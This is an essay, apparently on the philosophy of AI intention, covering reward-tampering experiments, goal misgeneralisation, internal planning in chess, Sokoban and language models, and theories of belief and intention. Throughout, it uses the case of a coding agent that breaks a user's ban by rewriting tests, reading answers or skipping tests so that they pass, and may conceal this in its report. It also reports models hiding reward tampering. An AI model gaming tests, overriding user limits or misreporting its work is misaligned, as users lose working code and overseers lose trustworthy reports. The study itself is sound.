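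Part of the disagreement comes from the word "goal". The essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes a state that an agent acts to reach from the measure of how well it did. Once an agent's training ends, the process that improves its dispositions stops and it only chooses actions, whereas in people both continue together. The learning algorithm in the worked example does optimise reward, but that doesn't settle whether the policy does. The two are easy to confuse when "the agent" could mean either.

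### The reward-tampering experiment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an early test of whether gaming a task could lead to tampering with reward. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a series of training environments in which a model could earn reward dishonestly. In the first, it could echo a user's political views. In later ones, it could do more serious things, such as altering a checklist to make unfinished tasks look finished. At the end, the researchers gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the function that set its reward, but they never trained it in that setting.

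The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the change in seven of those. A comparison model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. Training away the flattery made tampering less frequent but didn't eliminate it. The researchers had told the models that they were in training and had given them a scratchpad described as hidden. Anthropic made no claim about how the models then in use would behave in realistic conditions.

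Turner argues that the rarity of tampering supports his view (he gives a figure of eight trials rather than 45). But the comparison model never tampered, which suggests that rewarding small dishonesties made the larger one possible. The experiment can't establish that the model valued reward, because a reward file and a checklist both record success, and a learned tendency to edit such records would carry over from one to the other. The results are good evidence that training can produce and spread a shortcut, but they don't show whether the model was following a habit or weighing its options.

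### Learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They call a trained system of this kind a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. Programmers write the training objective, which the training process uses to choose between policies. The learned optimiser chooses between actions using its own objective, which nobody writes and which is whatever training happened to produce that performed well.

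Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. The agent would earn the same reward whether its internal objective was to reach doors or to reach red things. If someone then puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent with the second objective will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

On this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure. Its behaviour alone can mislead, because an observer can always invent an objective that the behaviour maximises. For the bottle cap, that would be behaving like a bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. On some philosophical accounts of goals, a thermostat-like rule that keeps correcting towards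 some outcome might have a goal without searching through anything.

### The agent that ignored the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with the video game CoinRun that produced nearly the same situation as the red-door example. The researchers trained an agent to run and jump through levels full of obstacles and enemies. The agent earned a reward of 10 for touching a coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

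This is called goal misgeneralisation because the agent keeps its skill in new conditions but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. Unlike the boat's reward function, CoinRun's rewarded exactly what the designers wanted, and the agent scored badly on it once the coin moved.

This behaviour fits both "run right" and "run to the wall", so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time. The training method also included a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So the critic didn't track the coin, even though it was trained to predict reward, and the policy didn't stop where the critic's estimates were highest. Turner's claim looks right, at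 least for this agent.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

It is less clear that running right was the agent's goal. It adjusted to obstacles on the way, but, as with the boat, a learned rule linking pictures to movements could do that. Another experiment in the same study makes such a rule more plausible. An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys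 displayed in its inventory, in the corner of the screen. That looks more like a response to the appearance of keys than a plan for using them. Langosco and colleagues say that they use "goal" for a pattern of behaviour and that their work doesn't demonstrate a learned optimiser. Their results are evidence that training produced a rule that earned reward and that the finished policy followed it, but not that the agent compared alternatives.

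### Looking ahead in chess

To find out whether a network compares alternatives, researchers have to change something inside it. A network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a future move from those activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the move, but the network may not use it. If researchers alter that information and the network's behavior changes in the expected way, the network was using it.

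Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network proposes a move after a single pass through 15 layers, and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player follows up.

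For each puzzle, they made a slightly different board on which the network no longer favoured the original best move. They ran the network on both boards, then used activation patching, copying the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the follow-up move matters to the choice of the first move, patching the square where the follow-up will land should reduce the odds of the correct first move unusually sharply. In one layer, it reduced the log-odds by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 percent. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the one with the largest effect reduced the log-odds by an average of 0.55.

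The researchers used a more precise intervention to trace how the information travels. One component of the network passes information from the square of the follow-up move back to the square of the first move. When they set to zero the single number that controls this transfer, out of about 1.5 million comparable numbers, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also read the follow-up move with 92 percent accuracy, though that result alone would have been much weaker evidence.

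Jenner and colleagues called this look-ahead rather than search because they had examined one line of play and hadn't tested whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Corrupting the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other, as one would expect if it was considering both. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far as seven ahead. However, the network learned by imitating the output of an earlier version that used a search program, so its training favoured reproducing the results of search.

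The chess network doesn't always play a good line it has found. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move the same network would have chosen at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the middle layers had found the winning move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but the final output was a different and usually quieter move. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions. Adjusting the network's activations to steer it away from its late preference for safe play recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions. An internal search can therefore take place without determining the action, so anyone who finds one in a coding agent would still have to show that it led to the edit.

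### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so a careless push may make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game works and no planning program, although its network performed three rounds of internal computation before each move. The researchers counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted under their influence.

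Researchers trained probes to read, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the readings looked like routes connecting boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation, the plans they read out predicted its later behaviour better. In some examples, the agent first planned an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

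To test whether the agent's plan caused its behaviour, the researchers used two types of level, with 200 of each, in which a short route and a long route both led to a solution. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added to its activations the patterns that their probe associated with never entering the squares of the short route and with setting off on the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 98.8 percent of cases, compared with 27.8 percent for random patterns of similar strength. When the intervention targeted the route of a box instead, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent.

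The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans was the weakest part of this study, because it rested largely on examples. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) strengthened it in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by working out part of the mechanism in a similar network. That network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so an alternative can develop.

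These two studies give the clearest support for the claim that a trained system can itself look for a solution by comparing options as it runs. They also fit Turner's expectation about what training strengthens, because the plans concern boxes, squares and directions. But the researchers probed for movements and pushes, so the experiments don't rule out a representation of reward elsewhere in the network.

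### Planning in language models

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some argue that this makes them incapable of planning, because planning requires systematic search and the ability to go back. Rhyming verse is a convenient test, because a writer who chooses the rhyme word early can shape the line towards it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a line to follow one ending in "grab it". An internal feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the next line, and interfering with such features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

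Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans without written reasoning when its internal representation of a later word causes it to produce both that word and earlier wording that prepares for it. They tested the Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where choosing "an" over "a" depends on the coming word "accountant". Setting the features for "accountant" to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Where models had failed, raising such features to five times their usual strength greatly improved results. Neither change had much effect when the right article was the more common "a". In rhyming couplets, the models often represented a rhyme in advance but seldom chose the words before it to lead up to it.

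*What's the plan?* (2026) reports a related test on 23 language models. For a question whose answer was "an eye", the researchers adjusted the models' activations towards "heart". They report evidence that this affected the choice of article ("a" or "an") as well as the noun.

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use, so a probe result alone doesn't show that the model is planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes to look for the upcoming rhyme in the activations at the end of a couplet's first line, and found it in the largest models of three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this redirected up to 63 percent of the completions to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, because those models kept using the first line's last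 word as they wrote the second line.

Storing one word in advance is more like the chess network's look-ahead than like choosing among alternatives. Evidence of choosing among alternatives comes from a less common kind of model, which reasons in activations instead of text. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) decoded the probabilities that such a model gave to multiple-choice answers as it worked. The probability was first spread over several answers and then concentrated on one answer, which the model abandoned in 32 percent of cases, usually for the correct one. Replacing the wrong options with implausible ones shortened the exploratory phase by 54 percent. This test is less direct than patching because it changes the question rather than the model's internal state, but it shows that the process responds to how hard the choice is.

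A model's written reasoning may not be a reliable substitute for such experiments, even when it lists the model's options in plain words. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to play noughts and crosses on a three-by-three board. The model wrote out conditional plans of the form "if one player goes here, the other must block there", and its moves were the best available. But it also misdescribed the board. In one case, it counted two noughts and one empty square when there were one nought and six empty squares, and still moved correctly. A search based on that description would have examined a different position, so the written plan probably didn't produce the move. The model may have recognised a familiar pattern, or it may have represented the board correctly internally and described it wrongly.

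Longer written reasoning can still give evidence of how far a model explores. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the branching options in such text and reports short-sighted planning. It also warns that chess and Go are so common in training data that a model may be remembering good play rather than working it out, a problem that also applies to common programming tasks.

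The networks in these experiments were finding checkmates, routes for boxes, and words, not forbidden shortcuts. The experiments show that a trained network can look for something while it runs, but they don't show that the coding agent did so when it rewrote the test. To show that, researchers would have to find the internal state that represents editing the test to pass it, suppress that state before the agent acts, and see whether the agent tries another way to get the tests to pass. An agent that only had a habit of editing test files would not be expected to switch.

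## When is it justified to say that a machine intends something?

Even if researchers showed that the coding agent rewrote the test file in order to pass, not from habit, philosophers would still disagree about whether it intended the edit. Some think it need only have adapted its behaviour to get a pass. Others also ask how its internal states got their meaning, whether it acted for a reason, whether it had settled on a plan, or whether it was conscious. Philosophers developed most of these theories for people, who nearly always meet these conditions together, so machines are an unusually good test of which conditions matter.

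### Prediction as the test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance reasons from what the thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, and so can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. (The stance covers beliefs and desires as well as intentions.) Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires.

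He had already used chess computers as an example in *Intentional Systems* (1971). An opponent who tried to predict such a machine's moves from its circuits would fail. It is much easier to reason that the machine won't take a knight because it would then lose a rook. In a typical position, only about half a dozen of the legal moves are reasonable, so assuming that the machine wants to win rules out nearly all the rest.

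Dennett's stance is useful for a person or a chess computer because it gives us predictions that we couldn't otherwise make. This is his answer to the objection that the stance seems to apply to far too many things. A lectern, for example, behaves as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that we gain nothing by attributing these beliefs to the lectern, because we already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs to fit.

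But that could make belief depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict all human behaviour from physics alone and so would have no use for the intentional stance. Dennett answers that they would still be missing something objective. They could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker phoning in an order for 500 shares, but they would miss a real pattern unless they also saw that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

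In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, listing the dots in a picture of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of black and white bars with a few stray dots, a shorter message can give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Identifying each exception takes ten bits, so a plain list of exceptions no longer shortens the message once there are about ninety of them. A more efficient code could still shorten it by nearly a fifth with a quarter of the dots wrong, not counting the few bits needed to state the rule. A pattern can therefore be real and still have many exceptions, and Dennett thinks of people's beliefs and desires as patterns of this kind.

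He extends the point with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. Each square of a grid is on or off and has eight neighbours. At every tick, a square with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a square with exactly two stays as it was, and all others go off. This rule determines everything that happens, yet a large enough arrangement of squares can work as a general-purpose computer that can play chess. Someone who recognised the chess player could guess its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

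Suppose we run the coding agent twenty times. In ten runs it can edit the test file, and it does. In five the file is locked, so the agent writes a function that reads the expected answers from it. In the other five it can't read the file either, so it changes the settings to skip the failing tests. "It does whatever will produce a pass" describes all twenty runs, while "it edits test files" describes only ten. The first description also gives us some idea of what the agent will do next. On Dennett's view, we would then be justified in saying that the agent wanted the pass and edited the file to get it. If it had only kept trying to write to the locked file, it would be better to say that it had a habit of editing test files.

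It is less clear why the agent broke the user's ban. Dennett's rule is to credit a system with the relevant truths that its experience has made available, and the ban was in the agent's instructions. But a rational agent that knew of the ban and wanted above all to do as the user asked would have left the file alone. Perhaps the agent lost track of the ban, thought it didn't apply, or gave more weight to passing. Further runs could help decide between these explanations. For example, if the agent reliably obeyed bans that didn't get in its way, that would favour the last one. If the agent's behaviour is too inconsistent to decide, Dennett accepts that there may be no fact about exactly what it believes.

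Many philosophers object that behaviour alone isn't enough to show that a machine intends something. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored table, and most people deny that such a machine thinks. The usual answer is that no table that size could exist. Dennett argues more generally that rich enough behaviour severely limits what internal workings could produce it. A plain thermostat has a state that we can call a belief that the room is cold, but the same device could control the speed of a train if it were connected to a different sensor and switch. Adding eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel would make it harder and harder to find anything else its states could be about.

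This reply works better for a thermostat that has acquired such abilities than for a single edit to a test file, because in one run a habit and an aim can produce exactly the same edit. The objection therefore does not refute Dennett's theory, but it does rule out using the theory to conclude what a model wanted from one clever action.

Philosophers who apply the theory to current systems have mostly favoured attributing beliefs and desires to them, with reservations. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which combine a language model with a stored memory and a description of who the agent is. One such agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agents considered their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new. This agent is a good candidate for having desires by Dennett's standard. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hesitant in *Does ChatGPT Have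 a Mind?* (2024). They think language models meet the main conditions for representing the world, but find the evidence for stable dispositions to act inconclusive.

### Does a chess engine want to win?

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would be lethal, ask whether the chess engine Stockfish "wants" to win. They answer that this is "between you and your dictionary". An essay in the online magazine The Hinternet takes this as a retreat by people who once predicted that machines would develop malign intentions and now say that it doesn't matter whether machines have intentions at all. The essay argues that it matters for prediction whether an AI system is conscious and whether it wants anything.

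Both sides seem to be partly right. To predict Stockfish's next move, we only need to know that it picks strong moves, not whether it is conscious. But saying that someone "wants" to win normally lets us predict behavior well beyond the board. A person who wants to win will protest if someone tries to end the game early, may cheat, and may also lose on purpose out of pity for a child. Stockfish does none of this. It doesn't resist being switched off, because its search includes nothing about being switched off. If "wants" means only that the engine selects winning moves, neither the word nor its dictionary definition helps us predict what the engine would do outside chess.

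Whether a system is conscious is a separate question from whether it wants anything. Two systems with the same dispositions would act the same way even if only one of them felt anything. So knowing that a system is conscious helps predict its behavior only if consciousness comes with different dispositions, such as getting bored or shrinking from pain. It may well do so in animals, but nobody has shown that it must in machines. The broad range of aims that makes a human opponent different from Stockfish could in principle exist without consciousness.

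Some philosophers hold that desiring something includes having feelings about it, such as pleasure at the prospect of getting it and disappointment at losing it. On this view, the coding agent would have no desires unless it had feelings. One difficulty is that people still want to finish a degree while they are in dreamless sleep. Defenders can answer that a sleeper would feel something about the degree on waking, whereas a machine might never feel anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's, requires neither consciousness nor intelligence, so very simple creatures may have beliefs and desires. Anyone who thinks that wanting has to feel like something would see this as a reason to reject interpretationism rather than to accept that machines have desires.

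In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from the ordinary observation that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. Answering a question normally takes knowledge, knowledge involves belief, and acting on what one believes involves desire and intention. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, and they reject any argument that it is "just" some low-level mechanism, because people are also made of low-level mechanisms. The first step is the weak point, because someone who doubts that the model has a mind will also doubt that it answers questions in the full sense, rather than producing text that serves as an answer for us.

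Intention depends less on feeling than desire does. Someone can intend to go to the dentist on Tuesday without liking the idea or feeling anything in particular when they make the appointment, but we expect them to keep Tuesday free. So if the coding agent lacks feelings, that is a better reason to deny that it wants anything than to deny that it intended the edit.

A related view ties purpose to life. *Desire homuncularism*, which discusses a theory that the parts of a living thing have simple purposes of their own, draws on Terrence Deacon's idea that genuine purpose begins in processes that keep each other going. The parts of a living thing actively work to maintain it, whereas a typical machine merely resists change. A coding agent does nothing to keep its own hardware running, so it has nothing at stake when the tests fail. This is a serious reason to doubt that the agent can benefit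 from a shortcut. It is less clear why this would affect whether the agent took the shortcut on purpose, since people often intend things that make no difference to their survival.

### Borrowed meaning and human aims

John Searle distinguished three things that "intentionality" can mean. A thirsty person has a state that is really about water. The French sentence for "I am thirsty" is also about water, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its meaning is derived. When a gardener says that the lawn is thirsty, the gardener is only talking as if the lawn had a state about water. Searle grouped computers with the sentence and the lawn, because he thought their symbols have meaning only to us.

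John Searle published his Chinese Room argument in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shape and passes back the ones the book prescribes. Readers outside take these for a fluent speaker's answers, but the man understands none of it. A computer running a program also handles symbols by their shape alone, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

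On this view, the coding agent did not intend to change the test any more than a lawn intends to drink. We may say that it did for convenience, and its message reporting success means something because its readers know English. The most popular objection is that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the book, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he would still understand no Chinese. His critics answer that memorising the book would create a second set of abilities in the man's head, which understands Chinese even though he can't report it. I expect few people to change sides, because each side relies on a different intuition about where understanding has to show up.

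Several philosophers have applied the idea of borrowed meaning to language models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only when certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If that is right, the coding agent's report that all the tests pass isn't a false statement, let alone a lie. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the milder position that a model's output can be true or false because of its designers' intentions.

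Lederman and Mahowald first defend the view that a language model works like a library or a printing press, so that even its new sentences inherit their meaning from human text. They then raise a problem for this view. A model can make up a name for something that nobody has named before, and the name can't take its reference from earlier human use because there was none. One solution is that the model itself has beliefs and intentions about the thing it is naming.

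Shortcuts raise the same difficulty for goals. One argument against machine intentions is that when a system breaks a task into sub-goals, such as opening a file or running a test, each sub-goal makes sense only as a means to an end, and that end belongs to the person who set the task. This is quite convincing for an agent that does what its user wants. We explain why it opens a file by saying that the user wants working code.

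The agent that replaces the right answer in the test with the wrong one its code produces does nothing to make the code work. The edit makes sense only as a means to passing the test, which the user wanted only as a sign of working code. A defender of the argument can answer that the user did ask for the tests to pass, so the agent's goal still comes from a human, if only from the wording of the request. That answer is fair for this case, but it doesn't work for the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun. Its designers rewarded it only for getting the coin, and nobody asked it to run to the right, so either it had a goal that no human set or it had no goal.

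Someone who takes the second option needs a reason other than where the task came from, because people often act on goals that others have given them. A clerk told to file some letters intends to file them. An assistant who hides the letters in a cupboard to look finished also has intentions, though they differ from the manager's. The argument from human-set goals explains why we understand obedient machines through our own aims, but it doesn't show that a machine's behaviour is aimless when that behaviour is well organised and doesn't serve those aims.

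Powell, in an essay on recent evaluations of AI agents, reaches the same sceptical conclusion for a different reason. He accepts that agents exploit misconfigured systems and erase evidence of what they did, and he calls these strategies competent. But he attributes them to the openness of language, which lets a model endlessly recombine the traces of human writing, and denies that they reveal any intentionality of the machine's own. That may be a good account of where the strategies come from, but it doesn't explain why an agent that encounters a locked file picks the one recombination that gets round it.

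### What a state is for

Dennett looks for meaning in the pattern of behaviour and Searle in a mind that already has it, but other philosophers look to history. Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that an internal state represents something when it has the function of indicating it. He thought a state can acquire this function by itself through learning. Suppose a state in an animal's brain becomes active whenever a certain berry is near, and eating the berry makes the animal ill. Learning then links the state to turning away because the state indicates the berry. From then on, the state's content helps explain what the animal does. In most causes, meaning plays no such role. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, for example, it does so because of its pitch and volume, and the meaning of the word she is singing makes no difference.

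Ruth Millikan's theory also relies on function, but gives more weight to whatever uses the signal. When a small dark thing crosses a frog's view, it triggers a signal that makes the frog flick its tongue. The signal has survived because the thing was food and the tongue caught it often enough. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, the signal is wrong, even though the frog's eye and nerves are working perfectly. Theories of this kind can therefore explain error, which is difficult for any theory on which a state means whatever causes it.

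For a trained network, training would supply the history. If earlier training rewarded runs in which the tests passed, and strengthened some state because it indicated which change would produce a pass, that state has the function of finding such changes. Its content then explains the edit. Judged by that function, the edit is a success, even though we think of it as a failure because the code still doesn't work. If training had rewarded only honest solutions, and the edit came from imitating something in the training text, the same edit would be a malfunction.

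Davidson raised the best-known difficulty for such theories. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and by pure chance assembling an exact copy of him. The copy walks off and talks to his friends, but because it has no history, these theories imply that none of its states is about anything. Similarly, a file of random numbers might happen to match a trained network exactly. It would edit the same tests in the same circumstances, but on these theories it would have no function and no aims. Millikan accepts this result. She can reply that a newly assembled lump of muscle that happens to pump blood has no function either, and that a theory of representation doesn't need to cover accidents that never happen. But the copy would behave just as the original does, so anyone mainly concerned with predicting behavior will find it strange to insist on history.

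History may also leave open what an internal state represents. In the frog's surroundings, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly, so selection couldn't distinguish a signal for flies from a signal for small dark things. The toy network that told stars from moons by their position had the same problem. For the coding agent, "makes the tests pass", "satisfies whoever is grading" and "removes the error message" may have led to the same rewards. Knowing more about the training would narrow this down only if the training included cases where these led to different rewards.

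Dretske's conditions are easy to meet. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, points out that reinforcement learning and supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with correct answers, both produce systems that have learned to respond to particular inputs with particular outputs. By Dretske's criteria, the classifier that mistakes a green hillside for sheep is therefore an agent. Butlin thinks that only reinforcement learning yields agents, because it is sensitive to what an output leads to. A system trained this way can choose an output for its effect on later inputs, and so do well over a whole episode, whereas a classifier only gets better at each picture separately.

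Developers first train modern coding agents to predict the next token of existing text, which resembles the classifier's training, and then often use reinforcement learning to train them on tasks with many steps. An agent trained in both ways may have learned to run a test because the result will help it decide what to change. That would go beyond reacting to a prompt and would meet Butlin's condition for agency, though the boat meets it too.

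In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement-learning systems can have minimal agency, and that those which search ahead with a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) likewise holds that the essential property of any agent, natural or artificial, is the ability to model the outcomes of its possible actions. The boat probably does not meet this standard, while the Sokoban planner comes close. The coding agent meets it only if it predicted the result of the edit and made the edit because of that prediction.

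### Reasons and plans

On the standard philosophical view, an act is intentional if someone does it for a reason. In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe wrote that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason. Her example is a man working a pump. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank with water he knows is contaminated to poison the people in the house. These are all descriptions of one action, and each gives his reason for the one before. If the same man sneezes, the question does not apply in that sense.

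The coding agent's act has the same structure. It changes a number in the file so that the test will match the code, and it makes the test match so that the run will pass. Anscombe thought a person could act intentionally without going through such a series in their head. As Dennett emphasises in *Real Patterns*, she thought a theory of practical reasoning describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions", and would be absurd as a description of actual mental processes. So the absence of a written plan wouldn't count against the agent. But she did require that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, and a model's explanation of its edit may be only a plausible story composed afterwards. People make up such stories too, but we have other evidence that they usually know what they are doing.

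Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the act. A man may have a good reason to open a window but open it for a different one. He opens it because he wants air only if that desire, together with the belief that opening the window will let air in, causes him to open it. Davidson later saw that this isn't enough to make an act intentional. Suppose a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and realises that letting go would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally.

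For the coding agent to meet Davidson's condition, a representation of "editing this will produce a pass" must have caused the edit. Having the representation isn't enough, since the chess network found winning moves in its middle layers and then played others. Ruling out a case like the climber's would take further evidence, such as evidence that the representation also guided how the agent carried out the edit and corrected it when it went wrong. Philosophers have never agreed on a full definition of causing an act "in the right way", so it would be unfair to demand one only for machines.

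Interpreting internal evidence also depends on behaviour. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* discusses what would make an internal state of a language model a belief. The conditions it takes from earlier work include that such states should mostly be true and that they should fit together. So a state that represents "this edit will produce a pass" should be active mostly when an edit really would, and should agree with whatever else the model represents about the tests. Checking this requires giving the model many tasks and seeing how it does.

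Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks whether language models ever act for reasons. An interpretationist should grant that they do, because a model's answers are so predictable from what it seems to believe. But people usually answer questions because they want to help or to inform, and it seems far-fetched to credit a chatbot with those desires. Frankish suggests that the model has a single, narrow desire to make acceptable moves in a game of exchanging messages, much as a chess program only makes moves in chess. On this view, the coding agent's edit and its report of success would be two such moves, made with no wish to mislead anyone. The proposal fits a chatbot better than an agent with access to files, because a narrow desire to continue the exchange well doesn't obviously explain why an agent keeps working through obstacles for an hour before it reports anything.

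In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman focuses on what people do over time rather than on single acts. A person can want two incompatible things, such as spending Saturday at the beach and spending it at home, but can't sensibly intend both, because an intention settles what to do. *Agents and Philosophy* summarises plans in Bratman's theory as partial, because people fill in the details later, and hierarchical, because large aims break down into smaller ones. Plans also last, so an earlier intention limits what a person considers later. For example, someone who has bought a train ticket for Saturday stops considering the beach and starts working out how to get to the station.

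Under Bratman's theory, a single well-aimed edit is not enough to show that the coding agent had an intention. If, halfway through its work, the agent forms an intention to change the test, it should then look for ways to do so, avoid steps that would undo the change, and stop reconsidering unless it gets new information. An agent that decides afresh at each step and happens to arrive at the edit has not intended it in this sense. Bratman accepts the objection that people do many things on purpose without planning them, such as catching a ball. He separates acting intentionally from having a prior intention, so an unplanned edit could still be intentional, provided it served something else the agent was committed to.

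His best-known example helps answer whether the agent intended to break the rule, which the other theories leave vague. Two pilots each plan to drop bombs that will kill children in a school. The terror bomber wants the deaths because they will demoralise the enemy. The strategic bomber wants to destroy a munitions factory next door and knows that the children will die. Suppose each pilot considers moving some troops, which would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. The terror bomber has to reject the idea because it would ruin his plan, but the strategic bomber has no such reason to reject it. So only the terror bomber intends the deaths, although both pilots foresee them.

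The coding agent resembles the strategic bomber. If the user lifted the ban on editing tests, the agent's plan would work just as well, so breaking the ban was not part of its means. At most, it intended the edit and foresaw that this would break the ban. The same holds for most human cheats. A student who takes notes into an exam would be glad to learn that the exam allowed them. If cheating required an intention to break a rule as such, almost nobody would count as cheating. It makes more sense to require that the cheat knowingly breaks the rule to gain something. The agent's knowledge of the ban then matters more than any desire to defy it.

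If the agent rewrites the test and then writes a report designed to keep the user from noticing, however, the user's false belief is one of the means to its goal. We would then expect the agent to behave like the terror bomber by avoiding steps that would reveal the edit, even convenient ones. An agent that merely leaves the edit out of a short report does not meet this condition.

### Whose intention is it?

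All these theories assume that we know which thing is supposed to have the intention, but with a language model this isn't obvious. On one influential view, the model has no aims of its own and plays roles. It has learned from an enormous quantity of human text, including the words of careful programmers, lazy ones and fictional robots, and it continues a prompt as some character would in that situation. When a chatbot says that it doesn't want to be switched off, it may be playing a machine from science fiction. On this view, the coding agent plays a programmer who cuts corners, and any intention to edit the test belongs to that character.

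The role-play view offers limited reassurance, because a test file changes just as much when a model plays a programmer as when a real programmer edits it. Similarly, an actor who stabs someone on stage with a real knife has still stabbed them, whatever the script said. The comparison with an actor is also flawed in a way that favours the role-play view, because an actor has intentions apart from the character's, such as earning a living, and can stop acting. If the model has no intentions apart from those of its roles, we can't attribute the act to anyone other than the character. An interpretationist may then say that the character is the agent for as long as it lasts.

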